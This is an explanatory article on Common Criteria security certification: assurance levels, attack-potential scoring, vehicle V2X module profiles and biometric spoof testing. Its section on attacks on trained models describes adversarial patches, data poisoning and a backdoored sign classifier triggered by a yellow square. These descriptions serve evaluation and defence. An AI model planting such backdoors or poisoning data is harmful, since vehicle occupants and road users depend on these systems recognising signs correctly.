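# Security evaluation of autonomous systems that learn from data: Common Criteria and related schemes

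## Security evaluation against criteria, and systems that learn from data

Security evaluation against criteria checks how well a computer product protects what it is supposed to protect. The developer states what the product defends and against whom, an independent laboratory uses published methods to test the product against that statement, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The best-known criteria are the Common Criteria, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408.

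Governments wrote the criteria for conventional software and hardware such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Vehicles, robots and drones now also carry components whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The criteria do not forbid evaluating such a component, but it is less clear whether the result would mean much. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) contains a general warning that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products "can result in meaningless evaluation results".

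### From the Orange Book to the 2026 editions

The US Department of Defense issued the first widely used criteria, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, in 1983 and revised them in 1985. They were known as the Orange Book because of the colour of the cover. They ranked systems in classes from D up to A1, and each class combined a list of required features, such as labels for classified data, with a depth of checking. A vendor who had no use for military labels therefore could not get deep checking without them.

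France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK separated the choice of security features from the depth of evaluation. Under their Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which appeared in May 1990, the developer chose the security features and listed them in a document called a security target. Evaluators then checked the product against its security target, at a depth from E0 to E6. Canada published a third set of criteria in 1993. By then a vendor who sold to several governments could face several evaluations of one product, so the four European states, Canada and the US merged the three sets into the Common Criteria, whose first version appeared in 1996. The Common Criteria kept the ITSEC approach, offering catalogues of requirements to choose from instead of a fixed list of features. They can therefore be used for almost any product, but a buyer learns little from a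 certificate without reading the security target.

Version 3.1 was last revised in 2017, and CC:2022 replaced it in November 2022. CC:2022 has five parts: the general model, a catalogue of functional requirements, a catalogue of assurance requirements, a framework for writing more specific evaluation methods, and ready-made packages. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the minimum an evaluator must do. The participating governments adopted a *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023), and the laboratory company atsec summarised its dates in *CC 2022 Transition* (2023). No new evaluations could start under version 3.1 after June 30, 2024, except for products that conform exactly to a published set of requirements. That exception ends on December 31, 2026.

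The newest text is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). ISO/IEC published Part 5 in April 2026 and Parts 1 to 3 in May, along with a new edition of ISO/IEC 18045. The changes are modest. The foreword to Part 3 lists revised terminology and one developer action that the 2022 text had left out, and the final draft of Part 1 has a similar list of clarifications and corrections. Nothing on either list concerns trained models. Practitioners wanted the new editions because, as the users' forum CCUF (2026) reported in March, its members were struggling to apply CC:2022 together with 263 pages of errata.

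The governments behind the certificates publish their own version of the criteria, so an ISO edition does not determine which text a laboratory uses. In March 2026, shortly before the new editions came out, the Common Criteria portal offered CC:2022 with the errata as a mandatory supplement. CC:2022 first appeared as an ISO standard, and those governments decided separately to use it for certification.

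### One evaluation, from security target to certificate

Suppose a company makes the radio unit that links a drone to its ground station, and a customer asks for a certificate. The company first has to define the target of evaluation (TOE), which is the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory will examine. The TOE can be only part of what the company sells. For example, the company might include the encryption chip and its software but leave out the antenna and the maintenance port, in which case the certificate would not cover those two parts.

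The developer then writes the security target, which lists the threats (for example, someone within radio range sends false commands) and the assumptions about the surroundings (for example, the operator keeps the drone locked away between flights). The developer derives two kinds of requirement from these. Functional requirements cover what the product must do for security, such as authenticating the ground station before obeying any command. Assurance requirements cover the evidence and testing needed to show that it does so, such as design documents, records of the developer's own tests and an independent attempt to break in. Both come from the catalogues, in standard wording with blanks to fill in. Where the catalogues have nothing suitable, the developer may write a new requirement in the same form.

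Much of this work has often been done already in a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product. Groups of buyers, developers and laboratories write these profiles so that, for example, every firewall must meet the same requirements. A security target can claim conformance to a profile in three ways. Strict conformance means that it contains everything in the profile and perhaps more. Exact conformance allows nothing beyond the profile. Demonstrable conformance lets the developer solve the same security problem by other means that are at least as restrictive. In March 2026, CCUF listed nine active technical communities, for products such as databases, disk encryption, printers and biometric readers. None is devoted to vehicles, robots, drones or artificial intelligence, though the forum named artificial intelligence as an area where a new community might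 form. It also noted ISO/IEC projects on AI, including ISO/IEC 26160, which is to extend the criteria to AI functionality, and ISO/IEC 25959, on rating the effort needed to attack deep learning, the technique behind most image recognition.

The laboratory begins with the security target, since a product cannot pass against a target that contradicts itself. It then studies the design, checks how the developer controls versions and delivery, and repeats some of the developer's tests. The last step is vulnerability analysis, which the Common Criteria cover in a family of requirements labelled AVA_VAN, with five levels of increasing rigour. The evaluator looks for weaknesses, attacks the product, and estimates the attack potential that each successful attack needs. This score is the sum of ratings for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment.

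That score determines how a weakness affects the verdict. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker of the strength assumed in the evaluation can use it in the intended environment, and residual if using it takes more effort than that attacker can bring. In an evaluation that assumes an attacker of basic strength, the radio unit fails if an evaluator forges a command to the drone with a laptop and a few days' work. If the forgery takes a chip laboratory and months of preparation, the unit can pass with the weakness still in it.

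The laboratory sends its report to the certification body, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. According to the Cyber Centre's *Certified products*, Canada's certification body requires every certificate to be accompanied by the security target and a certification report with advice on using the product securely.

The last role belongs to the buyer, whom the standard calls the risk owner. The laboratory does not check the buyer's premises, so Part 1 of the Common Criteria leaves the buyer to check whether the threats in the security target match the buyer's own, whether the real surroundings fit the assumptions, and whether staff install and run the product as the guidance prescribes. If any of these checks fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance.

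The assumptions behind a certificate can make it provide much less assurance than it seems to. Microsoft obtained certificates for versions of Windows on the assumption that every other system on the network was under the same management and followed the same security rules, which rarely holds for a computer on the internet. A certificate can also remain in force after a flaw is found in the product. In 2017 researchers found a flaw, ROCA, in how certain certified smart-card chips generated encryption keys. The security target had claimed a standard method and the laboratory had accepted the vendor's own, yet the French and German certification bodies did not revoke the certificates. In its *Common Criteria* guidance, the Cyber Centre treats certification as one part of a risk assessment, alongside factors such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

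### Assurance levels and recognition between states

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) groups assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, so developers seldom pick requirements one by one. Each level requires more evidence than the one below. The table gives the levels' official names, shortened for the top three.

| Level | Name | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker to resist | Main addition |
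|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic, using public knowledge | Tests against an interface specification; no help from the developer needed |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Basic design description and the developer's test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development site |
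| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | Modular design and source code |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Semi-formal design; well-structured internals |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified | AVA_VAN.5 | High | Formal model of selected security policies |
| EAL7 | Formally verified | AVA_VAN.5 | High | Formal high-level design; evaluator repeats all developer tests |

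A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more rigorously, not that it has more security features. Two EAL4 firewalls may have quite different features. Developers can add requirements to a level or substitute stricter ones, but they cannot remove any. An EAL4 evaluation with such additions is usually written "EAL4+". EAL4 is about the highest level that a developer can economically reach with an existing product. Above it, the developer usually has to design the product for evaluation from the start.

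Certificates matter commercially because states accept each other's. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, 18 states issue certificates and another 18 only recognise them, according to the list on the Common Criteria portal in August 2026. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises them. In a notice under *News and Events* on the portal, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and pointed to weak demand from developers.

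Under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, states also accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 where an international technical community has written the protection profile. Anything higher counts as EAL2 abroad, although a group of European states has long recognised higher levels among themselves. Most member states would therefore treat a vehicle maker's EAL5 certificate as EAL2 if it was not based on such a profile.

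The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 sets three assurance levels for EU certification schemes. "Basic" addresses known, elementary risks, and a review of the technical documents can suffice. "Substantial" addresses attackers with limited skills and resources, and evaluators must check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test the security functions. "High" addresses state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and calls for penetration testing, in which evaluators attack the product.

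The EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, uses only the upper two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 correspond to "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3 through AVA_VAN.5 correspond to "high". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scheme's supporting documents, and the EU adopted new versions of some of them in December 2025. Many of the supporting documents deal with smart cards and chips, which European laboratories have the most experience evaluating.

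### The parts of a learning-enabled autonomous system

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a vehicle, robot or drone that acts without constant human control and relies on at least one component trained from data. Engineers usually describe it as four stages in sequence. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw measurements. Perception turns these into a description of the surroundings, which might include a pedestrian twenty metres ahead and a stop sign on the right. Planning predicts what the pedestrian will do and picks a path and a speed. Control converts the path into steering and braking, or into rotor speeds on a drone, many times a second.

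Perception is almost always trained, because nobody has managed to write rules by hand that reliably find pedestrians in camera images. In planning, developers commonly train the part that predicts what other road users will do, while the choice of path may come from a trained model, hand-written rules or both. Control in cars and drones mostly uses conventional equations, though walking robots often have trained controllers. The sensors are ordinary hardware running ordinary software. Some developers train a single model that goes straight from camera images to a planned path, so an evaluator can't cleanly separate perception from planning.

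A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights, often many millions of them. During training, a program runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The vehicle then contains a file of weights and a comparatively short program that applies them to each new image.

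### Attacks on trained models

An autonomous vehicle is open to all the usual attacks on computers. Someone can steal its keys, forge its updates or jam its radio, and the existing criteria cover these attacks reasonably well. The attacks below target the trained model, and some of them require no break-in.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. If *f* is the model and *x* is an image that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*). When the attacker can edit the image file, "small" usually means that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, and a person looking at the result sees nothing odd. On a road, the attacker cannot edit the pixels and has to change the scene instead, usually with an adversarial patch,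 a printed pattern that may be plainly visible. A patch on a stop sign might cause a car's perception system to report a speed limit sign. The car's software still runs exactly as the developer built it.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is gathering training data. Suppose a company buys road images from outside contributors, and one of them slips in several thousand pictures of roadworks signs with false labels. A vehicle using the finished model may then miss roadworks signs wherever it drives. No laboratory was present at that stage, so the evidence has to come from the developer's records.

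Tampering of this sort can also leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. A model with a backdoor might read every stop sign correctly except those with a small yellow square in one corner, which it classifies as speed limit signs. Ordinary tests will not reveal the backdoor unless the tester happens to include a stop sign with that square.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by observing its outputs. For example, an attacker could buy one car, show its camera thousands of pictures of signs, record which sign the dashboard displays each time, and train a copy on the results. The copy has commercial value, and it also makes evasion easier. With only the car, the attacker is limited to black-box attacks, which rely on observing outputs. The copy allows white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model, and patches designed this way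 often work on the original too.

### What training does to the assumptions of an evaluation

The criteria, even at EAL1, assume that there is a specification to test against. The drone's radio unit is easy to specify because it must reject any command without a valid signature, and a tester can tell whether it did. A developer of a pedestrian detector can write "detects pedestrians", but must then decide at what distance, in what light, how far hidden behind a parked van, and how often. The labelled training images contain much of the real specification. When a tester finds a pedestrian that the model missed, it is hard to say whether the product has broken a requirement or made an error that its developer expected.

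Evaluators also need a design that they can read. From EAL4 upwards, they examine the implementation representation, which is the least abstract form of the product's security functions. Part 1 of the Common Criteria gives source code as an example. A file of weights seems to fit the definition too, since the product runs on it directly. But while an evaluator can spot a missing check by reading source code, nobody can read through ten million weights and find the ones that would make the product mistake a patched stop sign for a speed limit sign. The developer can therefore supply everything required without the evaluator learning much from it.

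A certificate applies to one fixed version of a product. Once the developer corrects that product, the old results may no longer be valid, and keeping the assurance requires a re-evaluation. With conventional software, the evaluator can compare the two versions and concentrate on the files that changed. Retraining, however, tends to change nearly all the weights, even when the developer added only a few hundred images of snow to the training data. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard has an optional requirement, ALC_TDA.3, for regenerating a product with well-defined development tools. But training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data produces a different file unless the developer has recorded and fixed every source of randomness.

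Finally, a test should give the same result each time. From EAL2 to EAL6 the evaluator repeats a sample of the developer's tests, and at EAL7 all of them, to confirm the reported results. Running a stored image through the same weights twice gives the same or nearly the same output, but results vary for a stop sign with an adversarial patch filmed from a moving car. Distance, angle and glare differ each time the car drives by, and a patch that causes an error in one frame may not in the next. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack has the effect the attacker wanted. Because the evaluation must end in a pass or fail verdict, somebody has to decide whether a patch that works in three attempts out of ten is an exploitable vulnerability.

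## A vehicle communication module: how evaluators rate attacks on conventional software

A car that brakes hard can warn the cars behind it by radio before their drivers see anything. The sending car signs each message digitally, and the receiving cars check the signature to confirm that a real vehicle sent the warning and that nobody altered it. The components that do this contain no trained model, and their evaluation shows how evaluators decide whether a weakness in a conventional product matters.

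### Two components, two protection profiles

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, divides this work between two components and has written a protection profile for each. Its *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS Station* (2026) covers the station, the on-board unit that writes, sends, receives and checks the messages. Its *Protection Profile V2X Hardware Security Module* (2021) covers the security module, a tamper-resistant chip that generates and stores the private keys and makes the signatures. The chip may sit inside the station's housing, but the station's TOE never includes it.

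A station may accept a message only if the format follows the European standards, the signature matches the public key in the sender's certificate, and the certificate is valid. It must also reject a message whose time stamp or position is too far from its own, and detect messages that someone has recorded and sent again. These certificates are called authorization tickets, and the station changes its own regularly so that nobody can follow a car by its signatures.

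The station's assets include the messages and the software, which need integrity and authenticity. They also include the vehicle's long-term identifiers, such as the licence plate, which need confidentiality as well. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium lists ten threats to these assets. A remote attacker, working by radio, through a rogue station or over the internet, might send fake warnings or track a car by linking its successive identifiers. A local attacker who has reached the vehicle's internal network might replace the station's software, or delete a revoked station from the list of revoked certificates so that the car trusts it again.

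The profile makes nine assumptions that narrow the problem. One is that the time, position and sensor data reaching the station are reliable, unless the station checks them itself. Another is that a certified or otherwise suitable security module protects the keys. The most important is that other mechanisms in the vehicle prevent a corrupted station from endangering the occupants. Because of these assumptions, the consortium considers resistance to a basic attacker sufficient and requires only EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2, plus a procedure for handling flaws. A carmaker that let the station's messages trigger the brakes without further checks would undermine this reasoning. Detailed plausibility checks are an optional package, so a station can meet the base profile and still accept a correctly signed warning about an accident that never happened.

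For the security module, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium lists four assets (the private keys, the data exchanged with the station, the module's services and its software) and seven threats. In one threat, T.KEY_DISCLOSE, an attacker extracts a private key and can then track the vehicle or sign false messages in its name. The consortium assumes only that whoever builds the chip into the vehicle protects it during installation. The profile requires EAL4 with the same procedure for flaws, and raises the vulnerability analysis from EAL4's usual AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.4, which assumes an attacker of moderate strength.

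The two profiles have reached different stages. The consortium revised the station profile after three evaluation reports and three rounds of comments from the certifier, and marked it final in January 2026. The text names the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI as the registration body but still has a placeholder for the certificate number. The module profile has been in use longer. BSI's *Protection Profile V2X Hardware Security Module* (2021), the German certification body's entry for the profile, lists TÜV Informationstechnik as the evaluating laboratory and gives the certificate's validity as December 2021 to August 2031. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, a page from a database of certificates, lists a certified product of this type, an embedded security module called CRATON2, with a Dutch certificate valid until November 2028. Such certificates cover one component, and the whole vehicle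 is approved separately.

### From a search to a verdict

The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out what the evaluator must do. It comes from CCMB, the board that maintains the governments' version of the Common Criteria, and it divides the vulnerability analysis into compulsory tasks called work units. AVA_VAN.1 has eleven of them.

The evaluator first checks that the product under test is the version and configuration named in the security target, and that it is properly installed. The evaluator then searches public sources for known weaknesses. For a station, these might be flaws in its operating system, radio driver or cryptographic library. At the two lowest levels, CCMB expects the evaluator to know what security bulletins and mailing lists report. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the evaluator must also search conference proceedings and university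 theses.

The evaluator also looks for weaknesses that nobody has published. At AVA_VAN.1 the material for this is thin, since the evaluator has only the security target, the user guidance and the product. At AVA_VAN.2 the developer adds a specification of the interfaces, a design description, an account of the security architecture and a list of third-party components. The evaluator reads these with general types of attack in mind:

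- bypassing a security function, for example by calling a lower-level interface that skips the check;
- tampering with the product or its data;
- attacking a mechanism directly, as in guessing a password;
- monitoring the product for leaks, such as variations in its power consumption;
- exploiting misuse, where poor guidance leads the owner to set the product up insecurely.

At AVA_VAN.2 this reading has no fixed structure. At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluator concentrates on areas of concern, such as an interface so complicated that the developer may well have made a mistake in it. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 the evaluator must plan the analysis in advance and apply it to all the design evidence. For the security module, the evaluator might plan to examine every command the chip accepts and ask what happens if the station sends it malformed, out of order or during start-up. At every level, the evaluator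 checks whether the developer implemented a cryptographic algorithm correctly, but does not look for weaknesses in the algorithm itself.

The search produces a list of potential vulnerabilities. The evaluator may strike out those that could not be exploited in the intended environment, but must record the reason. An assumption in the security target can be such a reason. For example, the station profile assumes a reliable source of time and position, so an evaluator could strike out an attack that depends on feeding the car a false satellite signal.

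The evaluator then runs penetration tests for the remaining entries. The evaluator describes each test in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it, including the equipment, starting conditions and expected result. If something unexpected turns up, the evaluator may run unplanned tests but must record them too. The product fails if any attack succeeds with less effort than its AVA_VAN level requires it to withstand.

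### The attack potential table

To compare efforts, the evaluator rates each attack on five factors and adds up the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
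| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke types: 9 |

Elapsed time is the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while critical knowledge is known to a few individuals. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. It is rated "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can readily download or buy. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive or tightly controlled.

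The factors can partly replace one another. An expert may do in a week what takes a proficient attacker two months, and the evaluator must consider the combination with the lower score. A freely available attack tool also lowers the expertise needed, so an attack's score can fall after certification even though the product has not changed.

The total determines which levels a product can still meet once the attack has succeeded:

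| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels still met | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | all | none |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 share a threshold and differ only in how thoroughly the evaluator searches. Each total rates a single attack, and CCMB warns that several weaknesses with high scores may be easier to exploit in combination. The table also has no row for chance. If an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence, the evaluator may depart from the calculated rating but must justify this. Chance matters little for a signature check, which either works or doesn't, but it would matter a good deal for a component that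 makes occasional errors. The draft ISO/IEC 25959 adapts the table to deep learning.

These values are from the 2022 edition. ISO/IEC's list of main changes in the May 2026 edition includes revised terminology and work units but no new scores. The annex on vulnerability assessment, which contains the tables in the 2022 edition, has changed from informative (advice) to normative (required).

### One attack on the module, two verdicts

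The following attack on the security module is invented, but the points come from the table. Suppose the chip's power consumption varies slightly with the secret values it handles while signing. An attacker who records the power consumption over enough signatures can calculate the private key. The attacker wants to send false warnings in the name of one particular car.

The keys that sign messages belong to authorization tickets, and a ticket may expire before the attacker can use it. CCMB gives the example of a key that changes every week and an attack that takes two weeks, for which the window of opportunity is "none". The attacker therefore targets the enrolment key, which the car uses to request new tickets.

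An expert (6 points) buys a few modules of the same type and spends a month developing the attack (4), needing only the published documentation (0). The attacker uses fewer than ten samples and then needs a few hours with the target car, perhaps while it is in a workshop (1). The measurements require power analysis tools, which CCMB cites as an example of specialised equipment (4).

4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15

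Fifteen points is a moderate attack potential. The module's profile requires AVA_VAN.4, which the module fails if any attack of 19 points or less succeeds, so the weakness counts as exploitable and the module fails. If the consortium had kept AVA_VAN.3, the usual level for EAL4, the limit would have been 13 points. The weakness would then have counted as residual, and the module could have passed.

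To pass at AVA_VAN.4, the developer could leave the weakness in place and make the attack harder, for example by adding random variations to the power consumption. If the attacker then needed three months to develop the attack, the time would count 10 points instead of 4 and the total would be 21. The weakness would be residual at AVA_VAN.4 but still exploitable at AVA_VAN.5.

Some weaknesses make a product fail at every level. Suppose a malformed message makes the station skip its signature check. A proficient attacker (3) might find this flaw within two weeks (2), using public information, a laptop and an ordinary radio transmitter, without touching the car. The total is 5, which is too low even for AVA_VAN.1.

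### What the report and the certificate reveal

The laboratory describes both kinds of weakness in its evaluation technical report. For each one, CCMB requires the evaluator to state how it was found, which functional requirement it violates, whether it is exploitable or residual, and the points for all five factors. After a failure, the developer can change the product and pay for another round of tests. The certification body can still issue the certificate if the report describes residual weaknesses.

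Buyers do not see this report. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, explains that schemes publish the security target and a certification report but keep the evaluation technical report confidential. The certificate gives the assurance level. From "AVA_VAN.4", a buyer can conclude that the laboratory found no successful attack rated at 19 points or less, but cannot tell whether it found one rated at 21.

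That loses useful information, since the margin above the threshold matters to someone who plans to keep a vehicle for fifteen years. But a published description of a residual vulnerability would give attackers some of the knowledge that evaluators assumed they would have to work for when scoring the attack.

### How much depends on the evaluator

Another evaluator might have judged that the power attack needed two months and documents available only under a non-disclosure agreement. The total would then be 7 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 21, and the module would pass at AVA_VAN.4. Such differences in judgement can change the result because the bands are narrow compared with the steps in the table. The enhanced-basic band covers only four totals, and moving from restricted to sensitive knowledge adds four points.

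CCMB acknowledges much of this, describing the values as "not mathematically proven" and allowing adjustments for particular technologies. Evaluators may pick intermediate values for cases near a boundary, and they often estimate the effort of an attack without carrying it out in full.

Even CCMB's own worked example, a terminal protected by a four- to six-digit number, is open to argument. In the worst case the user picks four different digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after removing forbidden sequences such as 3456. At one guess a minute, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. CCMB describes the access as "easy" and gives the attack a total of 1 point. But the time alone is worth 1 point and easy access adds another, so the total is right only if the access counts as unlimited. CCMB also rates this result below basic, although its table assigns everything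 from 0 to 9 to basic. The terminal would fail either way, but the example shows that careful people can easily read the same table differently.

Shared rules and oversight by the certification body are meant to keep evaluators' ratings consistent. Evaluators all use the same table and must record a value and a reason for each factor, so a dispute over whether an attack rates 15 or 21 points can be reduced to two specific questions about time and documents. The certification body can put those questions to the laboratory, which can sometimes answer convincingly only by carrying out the whole attack and rating the resources it actually took. The certification body also supervises the evaluators' competence and can issue binding guidance for a type of product.

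This is a good answer for attacks that laboratories see often. It is weaker for new attacks, because there are few earlier ratings to compare. CCMB also gives no measurement of how often two laboratories reach the same score. Reviewers can correct scores only for attacks on the list. If the evaluator never thought of measuring the chip's power consumption, there is no score to dispute. I think this is the more serious way the result depends on the evaluator.

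### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Patel examines the evaluation from the laboratory's side. The study draws on the standard and its methodology, public security targets and certification reports, earlier research, and Patel's own work as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel included a type of failure only if it recurs across vendors, it appears in an identifiable work unit, and the product team could have prevented it. The nine resulting classes follow the course of an evaluation.

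| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The boundary of the TOE is badly drawn | The certificate leaves out functions that customers rely on |
| E2 | The product cannot meet the chosen profile | The profile demands local storage for logs and the device has none |
| E3 | The product does not do what its security target claims | Of twelve claimed sets of encryption algorithms, the device offers nine |
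| E4 | The evidence is incomplete or unsuitable | A capture shows that the device refused a login, but not why |
| E5 | The developer does not fully understand its bought-in cryptography | A chip supplier will not document its source of random numbers |
| E6 | Tests concentrate on what is easy to test | The laboratory tests a device thoroughly as a server and barely as a client |
| E7 | Buyers expect too much of the vulnerability analysis | They imagine weeks of attacks by specialists |
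| E8 | The guidance does not lead to the certified configuration | A setting disappears when the device restarts |
| E9 | The product changes after certification | A security patch takes the owner off the certified version |

Patel traces seven of the classes to decisions that product teams make, often years before the evaluation. E7 and E9 result from how the Common Criteria work, so better preparation can only make them less severe. Patel makes no claim about how common each failure is, and the study's first-hand material comes from one person's practical experience at one laboratory. Patel describes E7 as the class furthest from that experience.

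Even so, E7 is directly relevant to the vehicle modules. Work units can require an evaluator to search, form hypotheses and test them, but they cannot guarantee that the evaluator will find an unknown flaw. The depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel gives the example of a certified device for entering card PINs. Researchers defeated it by making a small hole in the case and connecting a paperclip to an internal line, an attack cheaper than anyone in the evaluation had considered.

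The criticism applies more strongly to the station than to the security module. Patel is mostly discussing US evaluations, which assume a basic attacker, as the station profile does. AVA_VAN.4 requires a planned analysis and assumes a stronger attacker, although the ROCA flaw shows that chips certified at high levels can also fail. Patel also notes that evaluators searching public sources cannot find flaws in a software library if they don't know the product contains it. The 2022 edition partly solves this problem by requiring a list of third-party components at AVA_VAN.2.

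Patel sees a more basic difficulty with products that contain AI. The Common Criteria work best when a claim is a list that a tester can check entry by entry. Most of the station's requirements fit this model, since a tester can send messages with a wrong signature, an expired certificate or an old time stamp and see whether the station rejects each one. A trained model's behaviour cannot be listed like this, and people discover its typical failures by experiment instead of deriving them from a specification. Patel found early work on keeping certificates for such products up to date, but considers it unresolved what a functional requirement for a classifier should claim and how a laboratory would test it.

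## Fingerprint readers: certifying a component that sometimes errs

Evaluators had to deal with biometric readers that sometimes make errors long before they had to consider a car's perception system. A fingerprint reader never captures the same image twice, because the finger lies at a different angle or the skin is drier. The reader therefore calculates how similar the new image is to the stored one and accepts the finger if the score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, the reader accepts fewer strangers but rejects the owner more often.

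An attacker can also copy the owner's fingerprint in silicone. Many readers therefore include a spoof detector, which checks for signs that a finger is artificial, such as an unusual temperature. The detector makes errors too, so a certification body has to decide how many to accept.

### A standard set of fake fingers

BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile* (2009) covers only the spoof detector and leaves recognizing the person to the system behind it. The Common Criteria catalogue contained no suitable functional requirement, so the profile defines a new one, which requires the detector to classify a finger as either genuine or fake. The detector may also pass a score to that system, but users must not see the score, since an attacker could use it to improve a fake.

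Nobody can test a detector against every possible fake. BSI therefore refers to a toolbox that describes a standard set of fake fingers, and the detector must recognise all of them. Evaluators must also follow separate guidance on how to test this kind of product.

The profile is based on EAL2 but omits AVA_VAN.2, the vulnerability analysis, and adds a procedure for handling flaws. BSI acknowledges that such an evaluation deliberately excludes attackers who invent a new kind of fake. It recommends using a sister profile, which includes threats and a vulnerability analysis, where possible. According to TÜV Informationstechnik (2010), the laboratory whose staff wrote the 2009 profile, the developer's procedure for handling flaws must cover new fakes, so these are dealt with in maintenance after certification.

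BSI's *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile (BMPP)* (2021) extends the approach to other biometric characteristics. It again omits the vulnerability analysis and assumes an attacker who concentrates on the obvious fakes evaluators have already tried. The profile's certificate is valid until February 2032, according to BSI's certification report (2022).

### Searching for an attack or measuring a rate

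*Security Evaluation of Vascular Biometrics* (Otsuka and Ohki, 2016) contrasts two ways of judging a biometric product. Under the Common Criteria, the product counts as secure if the tester searches for an attack within the assumed attack potential and finds none. Under ISO/IEC 30107, the tester presents fakes many times and reports the share that the detector wrongly classifies as genuine. The tester calculates this rate separately for each "species", a class of fakes made by a common production method (Busch, 2024).

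A search for fakes may find one that works once without showing whether it would work again. Measuring a rate shows how often a known fake works, but not how other fakes would perform. The testing part of ISO/IEC 30107 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explicitly excludes vulnerability assessment.

BSI did not adopt the standard's full set of metrics for its 2021 profile because it considered them unsuitable for this kind of certification. It also warns that error rates can mislead. A developer can bring the false match rate close to zero by accepting more false rejections, and measuring a very low rate takes more independent trials than most test budgets allow.

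Evaluators often find no effective attack, and they may not know whether the product is strong or their fakes were poor. Otsuka and Ohki illustrated this problem with a scanner that reads the pattern of veins in a finger. They made four types of fake by printing vein images on either thick paper or transparent film and enhancing the images in one of two ways. The scanner never accepted two of the types, but it accepted the other two in 16% and 36% of comparisons. An evaluator who had tried only the two unsuccessful types would have found no effective attack.

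Otsuka and Ohki therefore want developers to give laboratories the sensor's internal specification. A laboratory can then build a simulated sensor and improve its fakes until the simulation cannot distinguish them from real fingers. Their experiment was preliminary and used the index fingers of only two people.

### How current profiles combine the two

BIO-iTC, a technical community of certification bodies, laboratories, vendors and academics, writes the requirements for biometric readers that unlock phones and similar devices. It published version 2.0 of its protection profile module in February 2025. The limits below come from the draft of version 2.1, *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026).

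| Error | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|
| Accepting another person who uses no fake | 0.01% |
| Rejecting the owner | 5% |
| Accepting a fake, spoof detection level 1 | 15% |
| Accepting a fake, spoof detection level 2 or 3 | 7% |

For the first two rows, the upper end of a confidence interval of at least 80% must stay within the limit. The requirement on fakes does not mention a confidence interval. A phone can also meet the module's requirements without any spoof detection. The three levels of spoof detection reflect how much effort an attack needs, rated on the community's own scale: below 10 points for level 1, 10 to 19 for level 2 and 20 to 29 for level 3.

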